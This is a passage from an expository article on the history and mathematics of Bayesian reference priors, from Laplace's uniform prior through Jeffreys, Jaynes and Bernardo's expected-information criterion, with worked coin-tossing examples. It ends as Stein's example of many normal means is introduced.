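# Reference priors: Bernardo's method of choosing a prior by maximising expected information

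## The search for a prior that adds nothing, from Laplace to Jaynes

A reference prior is a probability distribution that a statistician can use as the starting point of a Bayesian analysis to avoid adding information beyond the statistical model. The Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed the method in 1979. For a given model, it selects the starting distribution from which one would expect to learn the most as data accumulate. Mathematicians had been looking since the eighteenth century for a starting distribution that adds nothing to the evidence, and by the 1970s they had proposed several that disagreed with one another.

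A coin is enough to show the problem. Let θ be its chance of landing heads, which nobody knows. A Bayesian first writes down a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over the possible values of θ before any toss. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of the observed tosses x for each value of θ. For r heads in n tosses, in the order in which they fell, it is θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r). Bayes's theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of θ after the tosses:

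p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ and only rescales the posterior so that its total probability is one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

For coins, the arithmetic is easiest with beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b). After r heads in n tosses, the posterior is Beta(a+r, b+n−r), so a and b act like heads and tails counted before the experiment. For a coin, the search for a prior that adds nothing is largely an argument about how small a and b should be.

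### Laplace's uniform prior

Reasoning from data back to causes was long called inverse probability. Its first widely read presentation was a 1774 memoir by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, as Stigler (1986) notes in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*. A few years later, in *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, Laplace explained why ignorance should be represented by a distribution rather than a single number. Suppose two players meet, and the stronger wins each game with probability (1+α)/2 and the weaker with probability (1−α)/2. If we have no reason to think player A is the stronger, A has probability 1/2 of winning one game. Averaging over A's two possible roles gives a probability of (1+α²)/4 that A wins two in a row, which exceeds the 1/4 found by squaring 1/2 whenever the skills differ.

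Laplace took all values of a chance from zero to one as equally probable when nothing was known about it in advance. His example was the chance that a newborn child is a boy. He showed that after p boys and q girls, the posterior concentrates around p/(p+q) as the numbers grow. In the notation above, his prior is Beta(1, 1), and the probability of heads on the next toss is (r+1)/(n+2), which is known as the rule of succession.

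Thomas Bayes had used the same prior in his 1763 essay. Kass and Wasserman, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, report a reading by Stigler that is more favourable to this choice than usual. On this reading, Bayes's assumption was about something observable rather than about θ itself. He assumed that before n tosses, every count of heads from 0 to n is equally probable. If that holds for every n, θ must have a uniform prior. The assumption still depends on how one lists the possibilities. With two tosses, equal probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 heads give the sequence heads-heads probability 1/3 and heads-tails only 1/6. Someone who instead gave all four sequences probability 1/4, and treated all sequences of every other length as equally probable too, would be certain that θ is 1/2, and no data could change that.

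The rule of succession was also criticised for its predictions. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who worked out a case with 100 confirming instances and 1000 still to examine. The uniform prior makes the odds 1000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing with the first hundred. Harold Jeffreys, discussed below, thought that nobody's beliefs behave like this. The problem arises because a continuous prior gives the exact value θ = 1 no probability, so no run of successes can establish a universal law. Jeffreys and others responded by assigning a positive probability to the law itself. That helps when a law is a serious candidate, but it puts an opinion into the prior, which the uniform distribution was supposed to avoid.

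### Uniform in which variable?

A deeper trouble is that "uniform" means nothing until one has chosen a variable. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, then φ = θ² is not. The rule for changing variables multiplies a density by the rate at which the old variable moves with the new one:

p(φ) = p(θ) |dθ/dφ| = 1 / (2√φ)

A uniform prior on θ, a coin's probability of heads, gives φ = θ² a density of 5 at φ = 0.01 and 0.5 at φ = 1. But φ is the chance of two heads in a row, which is also a sensible thing to be ignorant about. Under Laplace's rule, someone who declares total ignorance of θ gives probability 1/2 to the claim that φ is below 1/4, while someone who declares total ignorance of φ gives it probability 1/4.

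The problem is worse for the odds ω = θ/(1−θ). A uniform prior on θ gives them the density 1/(1+ω)², which is highest at zero. The odds have no upper limit, so a uniform prior on them would be a constant function over an infinite range, with infinite total mass. Such a function is called an improper prior. It can still be used in Bayes's theorem if its product with the likelihood has a finite total. A constant prior on the odds becomes 1/(1−θ)² in terms of θ, and the posterior is proper only once the data contain at least two tails.

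Finite lists have the same problem. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example from Glenn Shafer about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If the two cases are life and no life, life has probability 1/2, but if the three cases are life, planets without life, and no planets, it has probability 1/3. Kass and Wasserman do not find this very worrying in practice, since a scientist can usually judge which list suits the problem. That judgement is harder for a continuous parameter. For a coin, it is unclear whether the natural variable is the chance of heads, the odds, or the logarithm of the odds.

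### Jeffreys's rule of 1946

Inverse probability fell out of favour before anyone settled the matter. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, finds that it stayed theoretically respectable until the 1920s, when the work of Ronald Fisher and then Jerzy Neyman eclipsed it for a quarter of a century. The British physicist Harold Jeffreys was the main exception. He debated Fisher in 1933–34 and afterwards, as Aldrich (2005) recounts in *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys*, wrote a full-scale Bayesian treatment of statistics, *Theory of Probability* (1939).

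Jeffreys's early rules gave a constant prior to a parameter that can take any real value, and a prior proportional to 1/σ to a positive parameter, such as a standard deviation σ. The second rule gives the same form of prior for any power of the parameter. If σ has density proportional to 1/σ, for example, then σ² has density proportional to 1/σ². Physicists care about this because some experiments measure the charge of the electron and others its square. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) point out in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* that this consistency does not extend beyond powers.

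The general rule came from Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*. It starts from the distributions of the data and leaves the labels aside. Calling a coin's parameter θ or θ² changes nothing about how often the coin lands heads, so a measure of how far apart two coins are will not depend on the label either. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution p relative to a distribution q:

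D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under p. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum. If p is a coin with chance 0.9 of heads and q is a fair one, then D(p ‖ q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368, in natural logarithms. D(q ‖ p) is 0.511, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Jeffreys added the two directions together, which gives 0.879 for these coins.

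Now move the parameter by a small step δ. The summed divergence between the old and the new distribution is approximately i(θ) δ², where i(θ) is the Fisher information:

i(θ) = average over x of [d log p(x | θ) / dθ]²

The Fisher information measures how sharply a single observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. For one toss, the derivative in the brackets is 1/θ if the coin lands heads, which has probability θ, and −1/(1−θ) if it lands tails. The average of the squares is 1/θ + 1/(1−θ), or 1/[θ(1−θ)], which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 at θ = 0.01. The same difference in θ is therefore easier to detect when heads are rare. The summed divergence between coins with chances 0.01 and 0.02 of heads is 0.0070, against 0.0004 between coins with chances 0.50 and 0.51.

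Since i(θ) δ² behaves like a squared length, √i(θ) δ behaves like a length. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to it:

p(θ) ∝ √i(θ)

The rule gives equivalent priors before and after a change of variable. For a new parameter φ, the chain rule gives i(φ) = i(θ) (dθ/dφ)². Taking the square root gives √i(φ) = √i(θ) |dθ/dφ|, and |dθ/dφ| is the factor by which any density changes when θ is replaced by φ. So a statistician who applies the rule to θ and then converts the prior to θ² gets the same result as one who applies the rule directly to θ².

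For the coin, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/√[θ(1−θ)], which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). It puts a probability of about 0.20 on values of θ below 0.1, where the uniform prior puts 0.10. The prior is uniform on the variable arcsin √θ, because the Fisher information is constant on that scale, so the rule amounts to applying Laplace's "equally probable" to arcsin √θ instead of θ.

The mathematician Edmund Whittaker refereed the paper for the Royal Society. According to the Society's catalogue, he was not greatly impressed but felt he knew too little of the subject to make a definite recommendation (Whittaker, 1945, *Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker*).

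Robert and colleagues remark, however, that Jeffreys gave hardly any motivation for his rule beyond invariance, and invariance does not single it out. One can multiply √i(θ) by any quantity that depends only on the coin's behaviour, not on its label, and the product is also invariant. Jeffreys himself seems to have wavered, since earlier in his book he allowed that for a coin one might as well use the uniform distribution. According to Kass and Wasserman, his view of such rules changed over the years. In 1931 he held that given data confer one and only one probability on a proposition, but by 1955 he was comparing priors to units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. On this later view, a rule does not have to be the only possible one.

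### Maximum entropy

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted the choice of prior to rest on more than convention. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he required that two people with the same information assign the same prior, and he offered two principles to achieve this.

The principle of maximum entropy, which he had introduced in 1957, deals with cases where something is known. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

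H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The fair coin has entropy log 2 = 0.693 and the coin with chance 0.9 has 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence computed above, because on a finite list the entropy of p falls short of its maximum by exactly the divergence of p from the uniform distribution. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with the information. If the only information is the list of cases, this is Laplace's uniform distribution. If the average of some function f(x) is also known, the distribution is proportional to exp[λ f(x)], with λ set to reproduce that average. Jaynes's worked example was an impurity atom in a crystal, for which earlier measurements had shown a moderate preference for certain sites.

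Jaynes defended the principle by counting. Of all the sets of frequencies that agree with the information, the one with maximum entropy can come about in by far the most ways over a very large number of repetitions.

One weakness of the maximum entropy principle is that its answer depends on whether a piece of information is treated as a constraint or an observation. Kass and Wasserman illustrate this with an example from Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose the average score of a die is known to be 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the die has landed on an odd number, Bayes's theorem gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. Maximising entropy again, with "odd" as an additional constraint, gives them probabilities of about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

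For a continuous parameter, maximum entropy has the old problem that the result depends on the choice of variable. If we replace the sum in the entropy with an integral, a uniform θ on [0, 1] has entropy 0, but the same state of knowledge expressed in terms of θ² has entropy −0.307. Jaynes fixed this by measuring entropy relative to a base function m(θ), as −∫ p log(p/m) dθ, which does not change with the variable. But when nothing further is known, this entropy is greatest at p = m, so m is itself the prior for complete ignorance. Kass and Wasserman say that choosing m is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

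### Transformation groups and the Haldane prior

Jaynes's other principle was meant to supply m. If a change in the set-up turns a problem into one that looks the same to someone ignorant of the parameter, the prior must be the same in both. For example, two observers count the clicks of a radioactive source whose rate λ they do not know, and their clocks run at different speeds, so that one observer's λ is the other's qλ. Changing variables gives f(λ) = q g(qλ) for their priors f and g. If both are equally ignorant, f and g are the same function, and the only function that satisfies the equation for every q is 1/λ, up to a constant. The same reasoning applied to an unknown centre μ and an unknown spread σ gives 1/σ. Such transformations form a group, so the method is called transformation groups.

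For the coin it is less obvious which transformation to use. Swapping heads and tails is too weak, because every Beta(a, a) survives it. Jaynes imagined a crowd of people with varied opinions about θ, each the reader of a different newspaper. All of them now receive the same piece of evidence. Bayes's theorem multiplies each person's odds by the same number a. If the crowd as a whole was in total confusion, Jaynes argued, the evidence should leave the spread of its opinions exactly as it was. In terms of the odds ω this is the problem of the two clocks again, and the answer is 1/ω. Converted to θ it becomes

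p(θ) ∝ 1 / [θ(1−θ)]

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed this prior in 1932. (Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss a different proposal he made that year, which puts a lump of probability on a universal law.) Haldane's prior is improper, with infinite mass at both ends, and corresponds to a "Beta(0, 0)" with no imaginary tosses. After r heads in n tosses, the posterior mean is r/n, the observed frequency. Jaynes considered this an advantage and called Laplace's (r+1)/(n+2) "a bit peculiar".

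Jeffreys had rejected the Haldane prior as too extreme. Ten tosses without a single head show why.

| Prior for θ | Posterior mean, 0 heads in 10 | 3 heads in 10 | 300 heads in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.3004 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.5/11 = 0.045 | 0.318 | 0.3002 |
| Haldane, 1/[θ(1−θ)] | none: the posterior is improper | 0.300 | 0.3000 |

With a thousand tosses, the choice of prior hardly matters. With ten tosses and no heads, the uniform prior gives nearly twice the estimate of the Jeffreys prior, and the Haldane prior gives a posterior proportional to θ⁻¹(1−θ)⁹, whose integral diverges at zero. Jaynes did not regard this as a defect. He gave the example of a chemist who sees one sample of an unknown chemical dissolve in water and concludes that the rest will too. The uniform prior gives the next sample a probability of only 2/3 of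 dissolving, while the Haldane posterior concentrates at one end, as the chemist's opinion does. Jaynes held that the Haldane prior describes someone who does not yet know whether both outcomes are possible. After one success and one failure, it becomes Laplace's uniform prior.

That is a fair description of the jar but a poor one of a coin, or of a drug trial in which none of ten patients had side effects. Hardly anyone would conclude from such a trial that side effects cannot happen. Robert and colleagues treat the undefined posterior as the main difficulty with the Haldane prior, which seems right for routine use. Jaynes partly conceded the point when he wrote that the choice between the Haldane and the uniform prior depends on the exact information available.

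### What remained open in the 1970s

These rules gave different priors. For the coin there were the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors, and in the 1970s the economist Arnold Zellner used a criterion of his own to derive another, proportional to θ^θ (1−θ)^(1−θ). For the rate of a radioactive source, Jaynes's two-clocks argument gave 1/λ and Jeffreys's general rule gave 1/√λ. The arguments for these priors started from different ideas of what it means to know nothing, so there was no common standard for calling any of them wrong.

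The other difficulty was with models that have more than one unknown. Jeffreys's general rule worked well for a single parameter, but when both the mean and the standard deviation of normal data were unknown, it gave 1/σ² where he wanted 1/σ. He therefore set the rule aside and treated the mean separately. Nothing in the rule justified separating those two unknowns or determined what to do in models where no parameter acts as a mean.

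## Bernardo's 1979 proposal: the prior from which data teach the most

Bernardo came to the problem from the design of experiments, the subject of his doctoral work in the mid-1970s. A researcher who can run only one of two experiments wants to know which is likely to reveal more. The British statistician Dennis Lindley had found a way to measure this twenty years earlier, and Bernardo used Lindley's measure to choose a prior.

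### Lindley's measure of an experiment

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) considered experiments run to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. He adapted Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of how much of a message gets through a noisy line. The unknown parameter θ is the message, and the data x are the noisy signal that reaches the statistician.

Suppose the experiment produces the data x. The KL divergence D(p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ)) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Nobody knows x in advance, so Lindley averaged over the data that the prior and the model together predict:

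I = ∫ p(x) D( p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ) ) dx

This average is the expected information. The divergence contains the logarithm of a ratio, and splitting it into a difference of two logarithms gives a second form:

I = H(prior) − ∫ p(x) H(posterior given x) dx

H is the entropy, the measure of spread that Jaynes used. Expected information is therefore also the average amount by which the data reduce the entropy.

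The two forms agree only on average. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one with chance 0.2 of heads and the other with chance 0.8. Someone has taken one of them out, and we give probability 0.8 to its being the first. One toss of it has these effects, in nats (units of natural logarithm):

| Outcome | Probability | Posterior for the first coin | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
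| Heads | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.193 | 0.223 |
| Tails | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.277 | 0.081 |
| Average | | | 0.126 | 0.126 |

Heads leaves us less certain, so the entropy rises, but we have still learned something, and the KL divergence is positive. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list this difference among the properties of Lindley's measure. They also note that the expected information is never negative, that it grows by less with each further observation, and that it stays the same when the data are replaced by a sufficient statistic (a summary that keeps all the data's information about θ).

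The expected information does not depend on how one parameterises the model, although the two entropies in its second form do. A prior that maximises it therefore has the invariance that Jeffreys wanted.

Bernardo gave the measure a further justification in 1979, which Ebrahimi and colleagues also describe. In it, a scientist must publish a probability distribution for θ and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the density that the distribution gives to the true value. The scientist maximises the expected reward by publishing an honest opinion, which is the prior without data and the posterior with data. The expected increase in reward from having the data is Lindley's I.

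### Varying the prior instead of the experiment

Lindley took the researcher's prior as given and compared experiments, but Bernardo (1979), in *Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference*, fixed the experiment and compared priors. He looked for the prior under which someone would expect to learn the most from the data. The more someone already knows, the less they can expect to learn. A person certain that a coin is fair expects to learn nothing from tossing it, whereas a person with a weak opinion expects to learn a good deal.

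Maximising the expected information from a single toss gives a prior that nobody would want as a neutral starting point. The uniform prior has an expected information of 0.193 nats and the Jeffreys prior 0.307, but a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails reaches the maximum, log 2 = 0.693, because one toss reveals which coin it is.

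Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and letting k go to infinity. Under any reasonable prior, the posterior then concentrates around the true value of θ, so the expected information approaches the difference between the information in the prior and perfect knowledge of θ. Bernardo called this difference the missing information, and the reference prior is the prior that maximises it.

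Bernardo lets the sample size go to infinity because he wants to maximise everything that could be learned about θ from this kind of experiment, and learning all of it would take unlimited repetition. Statisticians often take such limits because the exact calculation is too hard, but Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, says that this is not his reason. The expected information from a finite data set is a different quantity with a different maximum, so the reference prior is not meant to approximate any finite-sample prior.

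The reference prior for a coin is therefore the same whether one plans ten tosses or a thousand. Repeating a ten-toss experiment k times gives 10k tosses, and as k grows this yields the same limiting prior as repeating a single toss. The argument assumes independent observations. If each observation depends on earlier ones, as in a time series, the reference prior may change with the length of the series.

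There is a technical obstacle. To know a real number exactly one needs an infinite number of digits, so for a continuous θ the missing information is infinite under every ordinary prior. For a coin, quadrupling the number of tosses halves the width of the posterior and adds log 2 nats, or one bit, without end. One cannot pick the largest of several infinite quantities, but one can compare two priors at the same k. The reference prior π is the one for which

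I_k(π) − I_k(p)

tends to zero or a positive number for every rival p. When π is improper, one makes the comparison on bounded ranges of θ and then widens the ranges. It took until 2009 for Bernardo and colleagues to make this fully rigorous.

### A finite list of hypotheses

The obstacle disappears when θ can take only m different values. As the data accumulate, the posterior puts all its probability on the true value and its entropy falls to zero. In the second form of Lindley's measure only the first term is left:

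I_k → H(prior) = −Σ p(θ_j) log p(θ_j)

So the missing information is the entropy of the prior. The entropy is largest, at log m, when every hypothesis has probability 1/m, so Bernardo's rule gives Laplace's uniform prior for finite lists. If people agree on some further fact, such as the average value of θ, they can restrict the choice to priors consistent with it, and the rule becomes Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy.

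The answer doesn't depend on the model, as long as no two hypotheses predict exactly the same data. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.50, 0.51 or 0.90. The reference prior gives each value probability 1/3, and so gives 2/3 to a coin that is fair or very nearly fair. Separating 0.50 from 0.51 at odds of about 20 to 1 takes about 15,000 tosses on average, but this doesn't affect the prior, because the method assumes unlimited tosses. For finite lists, the new argument therefore gives a reason for the uniform prior, but the prior still depends on which hypotheses are listed, and the example of life around Sirius comes out as before.

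### Solving for the prior

With a continuous parameter the model does matter. The derivation below follows Bernardo and Ramón, in *An Introduction to Bayesian Reference Analysis*, and the 2005 chapter. Let x now stand for the results of all k repetitions. Since p(x) p(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ), one can average over θ last instead of first:

I_k = ∫ p(θ) { ∫ p(x | θ) log [ p(θ | x) / p(θ) ] dx } dθ

The quantity in braces is the gain to be expected if θ is the true value. Now define a function f_k that collects the part of it containing the posterior:

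f_k(θ) = exp { ∫ p(x | θ) log p(θ | x) dx }

The braces then equal log [f_k(θ)/p(θ)]. If f_k has a finite total c_k, dividing by it turns f_k into a probability density, and the expected information becomes

I_k = log c_k − D( p ‖ f_k / c_k )

This suggests that I_k is largest when the divergence is zero, that is, when p(θ) is proportional to f_k(θ).

Strictly, this step is not yet justified, because f_k depends on the prior through the posterior, so both f_k and c_k change as p changes. Bernardo and Ramón reach the same condition by the calculus of variations, which allows for this. The condition also follows from the fact that, at the maximum, the expected gain log [f_k(θ)/p(θ)] must be the same for every true value θ, which means that p is proportional to f_k. If the gain were higher for some values than for others, moving a little prior probability towards those values would raise the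 average.

So far the solution is only implicit, because the prior appears on both sides of the equation. Also, for a fixed k the prior that solves the problem typically consists of isolated points, even when θ is continuous. Large k removes both difficulties. With enough data the posterior hardly depends on the prior, so we can replace p(θ | x) with an approximation q(θ | x) that does not involve the unknown prior. The posterior from a constant prior usually works. With q, f_k and c_k no longer depend on the prior, and the KL divergence argument holds up to the approximation error.

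The function f_k(θ) grows with k, because the posterior becomes taller and narrower, but only its shape matters. One divides by its value at some fixed point θ₀ and takes the limit:

π(θ) = lim f_k(θ) / f_k(θ₀)

In short,

π(θ) ∝ exp { E[ log p(θ | data) ] }

where the average is over data from a very large experiment in which θ is the true value.

To apply the formula at a candidate value of θ, one imagines many data sets that this value could generate and works out the posterior density at the value for each one. One then averages the logarithms of these densities and takes the exponential. The reference prior is therefore high at values of θ that the data would pin down precisely if those values were true.

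### Waiting times

The calculation is short for the time between clicks of a radioactive source. If the source clicks at rate θ, the waiting time y has density θ e^(−θy). Suppose we observe k waiting times with total t. Starting from a constant prior, the posterior density is

q(θ | t) = t^(k+1) θ^k e^(−θt) / k!

Its logarithm is (k+1) log t + k log θ − θt − log k!, and we need the average of this when θ is the true rate. The product θt has a distribution that does not depend on θ, because changing the rate only changes the unit of time. So θt averages to a constant, and log t averages to a constant minus log θ. Putting these in gives

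(k+1)(−log θ) + k log θ + constant = −log θ + constant

Hence f_k(θ) is a constant times 1/θ, and the reference prior is π(θ) ∝ 1/θ. This prior is improper, but the posterior is proper after a single waiting time. After n waiting times with total t, the posterior mean is n/t, the observed number of clicks per unit of time.

Jaynes's argument with the two clocks also gave 1/θ, but Bernardo's method gives this prior for an experimenter who times the clicks. For one who counts the clicks in a fixed period, the model is different and the method gives 1/√θ. Whether a prior should change with the experiment in this way became one of the main disputes about the method.

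### Normal posteriors and the Jeffreys prior

In many models the posterior is close to a normal distribution when k is large. Its centre is θ̂, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable, and its standard deviation is 1/√(k i(θ̂)), where i is the Fisher information of one repetition. The logarithm of its density at θ is

½ log [k i(θ̂) / 2π] − ½ k i(θ̂) (θ − θ̂)²

Now suppose θ is the true value and average over the data. The estimate θ̂ closes in on θ, so i(θ̂) becomes i(θ). The squared error (θ − θ̂)² averages 1/(k i(θ)), so the last term averages −½. This gives

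log f_k(θ) ≈ ½ log (k / 2πe) + log √i(θ)

Only the second term depends on θ, so the reference prior is proportional to √i(θ), which makes it the Jeffreys prior. Jeffreys had derived it by requiring invariance, which many other priors also satisfy, whereas Bernardo's argument gives only this one.

Putting f_k into the expression for expected information gives a formula for any prior p:

I_k ≈ ½ log (k / 2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log [ √i(θ) / p(θ) ] dθ

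The first term grows with the number of repetitions at the same rate for every prior, so the choice of prior affects only the second term, which does not grow. If √i(θ) has a finite integral J, the second term equals log J minus the KL divergence of p from the Jeffreys prior. It is therefore largest, at log J, when p is the Jeffreys prior.

In effect, the prior gives equal probability to each value of θ that the data can distinguish, just as the uniform prior does for a finite list of values. After 10,000 tosses of a coin, the posterior for the chance of heads, θ, has a standard deviation of about 0.005 if θ is 0.5, and about 0.001 if θ is 0.01. A short interval near 0.01 therefore contains about five times as many distinguishable values as an equally short interval near 0.5. Giving these values equal probability makes the prior density about five times as high at 0.01 as at 0.5, which matches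 the ratio of √i at the two points.

### The coin

For a coin i(θ) = 1/[θ(1−θ)], and the total of its square root over the range from 0 to 1 is π (the number 3.14159, not the prior). The largest second term is therefore log π = 1.145. For the uniform prior, p(θ) = 1, the term is

−½ ∫ [ log θ + log(1−θ) ] dθ = 1

because each logarithm integrates to −1. When k is large, the uniform prior falls short of the maximum by log π − 1, or about 0.145 nats, however many tosses there are.

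That is a small difference. After 1000 tosses the formula gives 3.18 nats for the Jeffreys prior and 3.03 for the uniform. Someone with a uniform prior would need about a third more tosses to expect as much information. With only ten tosses the exact figures are 1.05 and 0.85, and the gap has not yet reached its limit.

The Haldane prior fares much worse. It is improper, so it has to be cut off before the ends, say at one in a million from each. It then falls short of the maximum by about 1.34 nats, and the loss grows without limit as the cut-offs move outwards. Most of its probability lies on coins that almost never land heads or almost never land tails. Its tiny chances are spread over such a wide range that even a very long run of tosses yields, on average, too little information to make up the loss. By Bernardo's criterion, the prior therefore expresses a strong opinion about the coin,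 although Jaynes offered it for near-total ignorance.

### When the asymptotic formula holds

Bernardo's 1979 argument for the Jeffreys prior was heuristic. Clarke and Ghosal (2010), in *Reference priors for exponential families with increasing dimension*, point out that Ibragimov and Hasminskii had already proved a version of the result in 1973, without using the name "reference prior". Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the detailed asymptotics in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (1990). They showed that the KL divergence between the true distribution of n observations and the one a Bayesian predicts grows as (d/2) log n plus a constant, where d is the number of parameters.

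*Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk* (1994) addresses the choice of prior. Its theorem requires independent observations from a single smooth model with positive Fisher information. The possible values of θ must also form a closed, bounded set away from the edge of the parameter's range. Under these conditions the error in the asymptotic formula vanishes as n grows, and the maximum is (d/2) log (n/2πe) + log J, where J is now the integral of the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information.

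The phrase "least favorable" in the title comes from a game in which a forecaster who does not know θ must commit to one distribution for the data, and loses an amount equal to the KL divergence of the true distribution from the forecast. The Jeffreys prior makes the forecaster's task hardest on average. A forecaster who uses it also keeps the worst possible loss close to the smallest achievable. In data compression, the loss is the extra code length that results from not knowing θ beforehand, which is about 3.18 nats, or 4.6 bits, over 1000 tosses of a coin.

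A coin whose chance of heads may be anything from 0 to 1 does not satisfy the conditions, because the normal approximation fails at the edges of that range. If a coin never lands heads, the loss is about 0.85 nats larger than the formula predicts, and further tosses do not reduce the excess. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, describe how to correct this with a prior that has slightly more weight near the edges than the Jeffreys prior. The problem is less serious for Bernardo's purpose because he maximises an average over θ, and the affected region near each edge has a width of order 1/k and a prior probability that shrinks like 1/√k.

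Clarke and Ghosal let the number of parameters grow with the sample size and found that the Jeffreys prior remains the reference prior if the growth is slow enough. For the means of independent normal variables, growth slower than the cube root of the sample size is enough. For the probabilities of many categories, they needed growth slower than the ninth root.

Communication engineers use the same asymptotics to find the capacity of a channel, the fastest rate at which it can carry information. In Shannon's theory, capacity is the largest expected information over all ways of choosing the message. Yang and Combes (2025), in *From Bayesian Asymptotics to General Large-Scale MIMO Capacity*, apply the asymptotics to radio receivers with many antennas, each of which takes its own noisy reading of one transmitted signal. The antennas correspond to the repetitions, and the best way to choose the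 signal depends on the Fisher information of a single antenna.

Bernardo's rule applies more widely than Jeffreys's because its derivation does not require the posterior to be normal. Suppose a bus runs at a fixed interval θ, and a visitor who does not know the timetable arrives at random moments. Each wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to θ. After k waits, the posterior starts abruptly at the longest wait so far, m, and falls away above it, so it is not close to normal for any k. Jeffreys's rule does not apply, since the range of possible waits depends on θ. With a constant prior, the posterior density at θ is (k−1) m^(k−1)/θ^k. The average of log m is log θ − 1/k, so the logarithm of the density averages −log θ plus a constant, and the reference prior is again 1/θ.

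### A standard for reporting

The resulting function depends only on the model and the quantity of interest, and Bernardo did not offer it as anyone's opinion. In the 1979 paper he described its purpose cautiously, as approximating the posteriors that would come from proper priors describing vague initial knowledge. He later moved further from the language of ignorance. In a dialogue published by Irony and Singpurwalla (1997), *Non-informative priors do not exist*, he said that every prior reflects some knowledge, and that a reference prior is the one whose knowledge lets the data dominate the posterior. He did not want such priors interpreted as probability distributions. They are positive functions to put into Bayes's theorem, and only the posterior has to be a proper distribution.

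In the same dialogue Bernardo said that probability is a measure of personal belief, and that he would not always be prepared to bet according to a reference posterior. The philosopher Sprenger, in *The Renegade Subjectivist* (2012), reads this unusual combination as an attempt to reconcile the subjective Bayesian framework with the need for objective inference in science. By "objective" Bernardo means simply that the answer depends only on the assumed model and the data, and he grants that the choice of model is partly subjective. He borrows a comparison from the statisticians George Box and George Tiao, who likened such a prior to a jury. Courts pick jurors with no connection to the case so that the testimony will outweigh their earlier ideas.

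The disclaimer about belief is necessary, since the Jeffreys prior favours chances of heads near 0 and 1 only because tosses locate them more precisely, which has no bearing on how common such coins are. The prior would be hard to defend as a belief about coins, but it has a clear rationale as an agreed starting point. For a given model, no other prior leaves more for the data to settle in the long run, though one can accept this result and still prefer a different convention.

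Bernardo called the prior a "reference" because he meant it as a standard of comparison. A scientist with real prior knowledge should use that knowledge, then compare the resulting posterior with the reference posterior to see how much the knowledge contributed. Suppose a doctor expects a treatment to work for about half of all patients and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had already seen 20 successes and 20 failures. Three of ten new patients respond. Her posterior mean is 23/50 = 0.46, while the reference posterior, which here comes from the Jeffreys prior, has a mean of 0.32. A reader who compares the two means can see that her estimate depends mostly on what she thought before the trial.

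## Several unknowns at once, 1979 to 1992

Most models contain more than one unknown. A laboratory that weighs a sample several times to find its weight usually does not know how much the scale's readings scatter either. The weight is the quantity of interest, and the scatter is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that the model needs but that is not itself of interest. Given a joint prior for all the unknowns, one can use Bayes's theorem to compute the joint posterior, then integrate over the nuisance parameter to get a posterior for the weight alone.

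With several parameters, the hard part is choosing the joint prior. The Fisher information becomes a matrix. Each diagonal entry measures how sharply an observation distinguishes nearby values of one parameter, and the other entries measure how far a change in one parameter can be mistaken for a change in another. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of this matrix. Berger, Bernardo and Sun note in their survey *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that maximising the missing information about all the parameters together often leads to the same prior. According to *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), Jeffreys saw immediately that his rule did not generally give sensible answers for several parameters, and he replaced it ad hoc in nearly every such example. He still assumed, like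 other Bayesians of his time, that one prior should serve for every question about a model.

### Stein's hundred means

In 1959 the American statistician Charles Stein published an example that shows what is wrong with that assumption. Suppose we measure each of 100 unrelated quantities μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀ once, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The precision of the measurements does not depend on the quantities, so the Fisher information is constant and Jeffreys's rule gives a flat prior. For any single μᵢ, this prior gives a sensible posterior, a normal distribution centred on the observation xᵢ with standard deviation 1.

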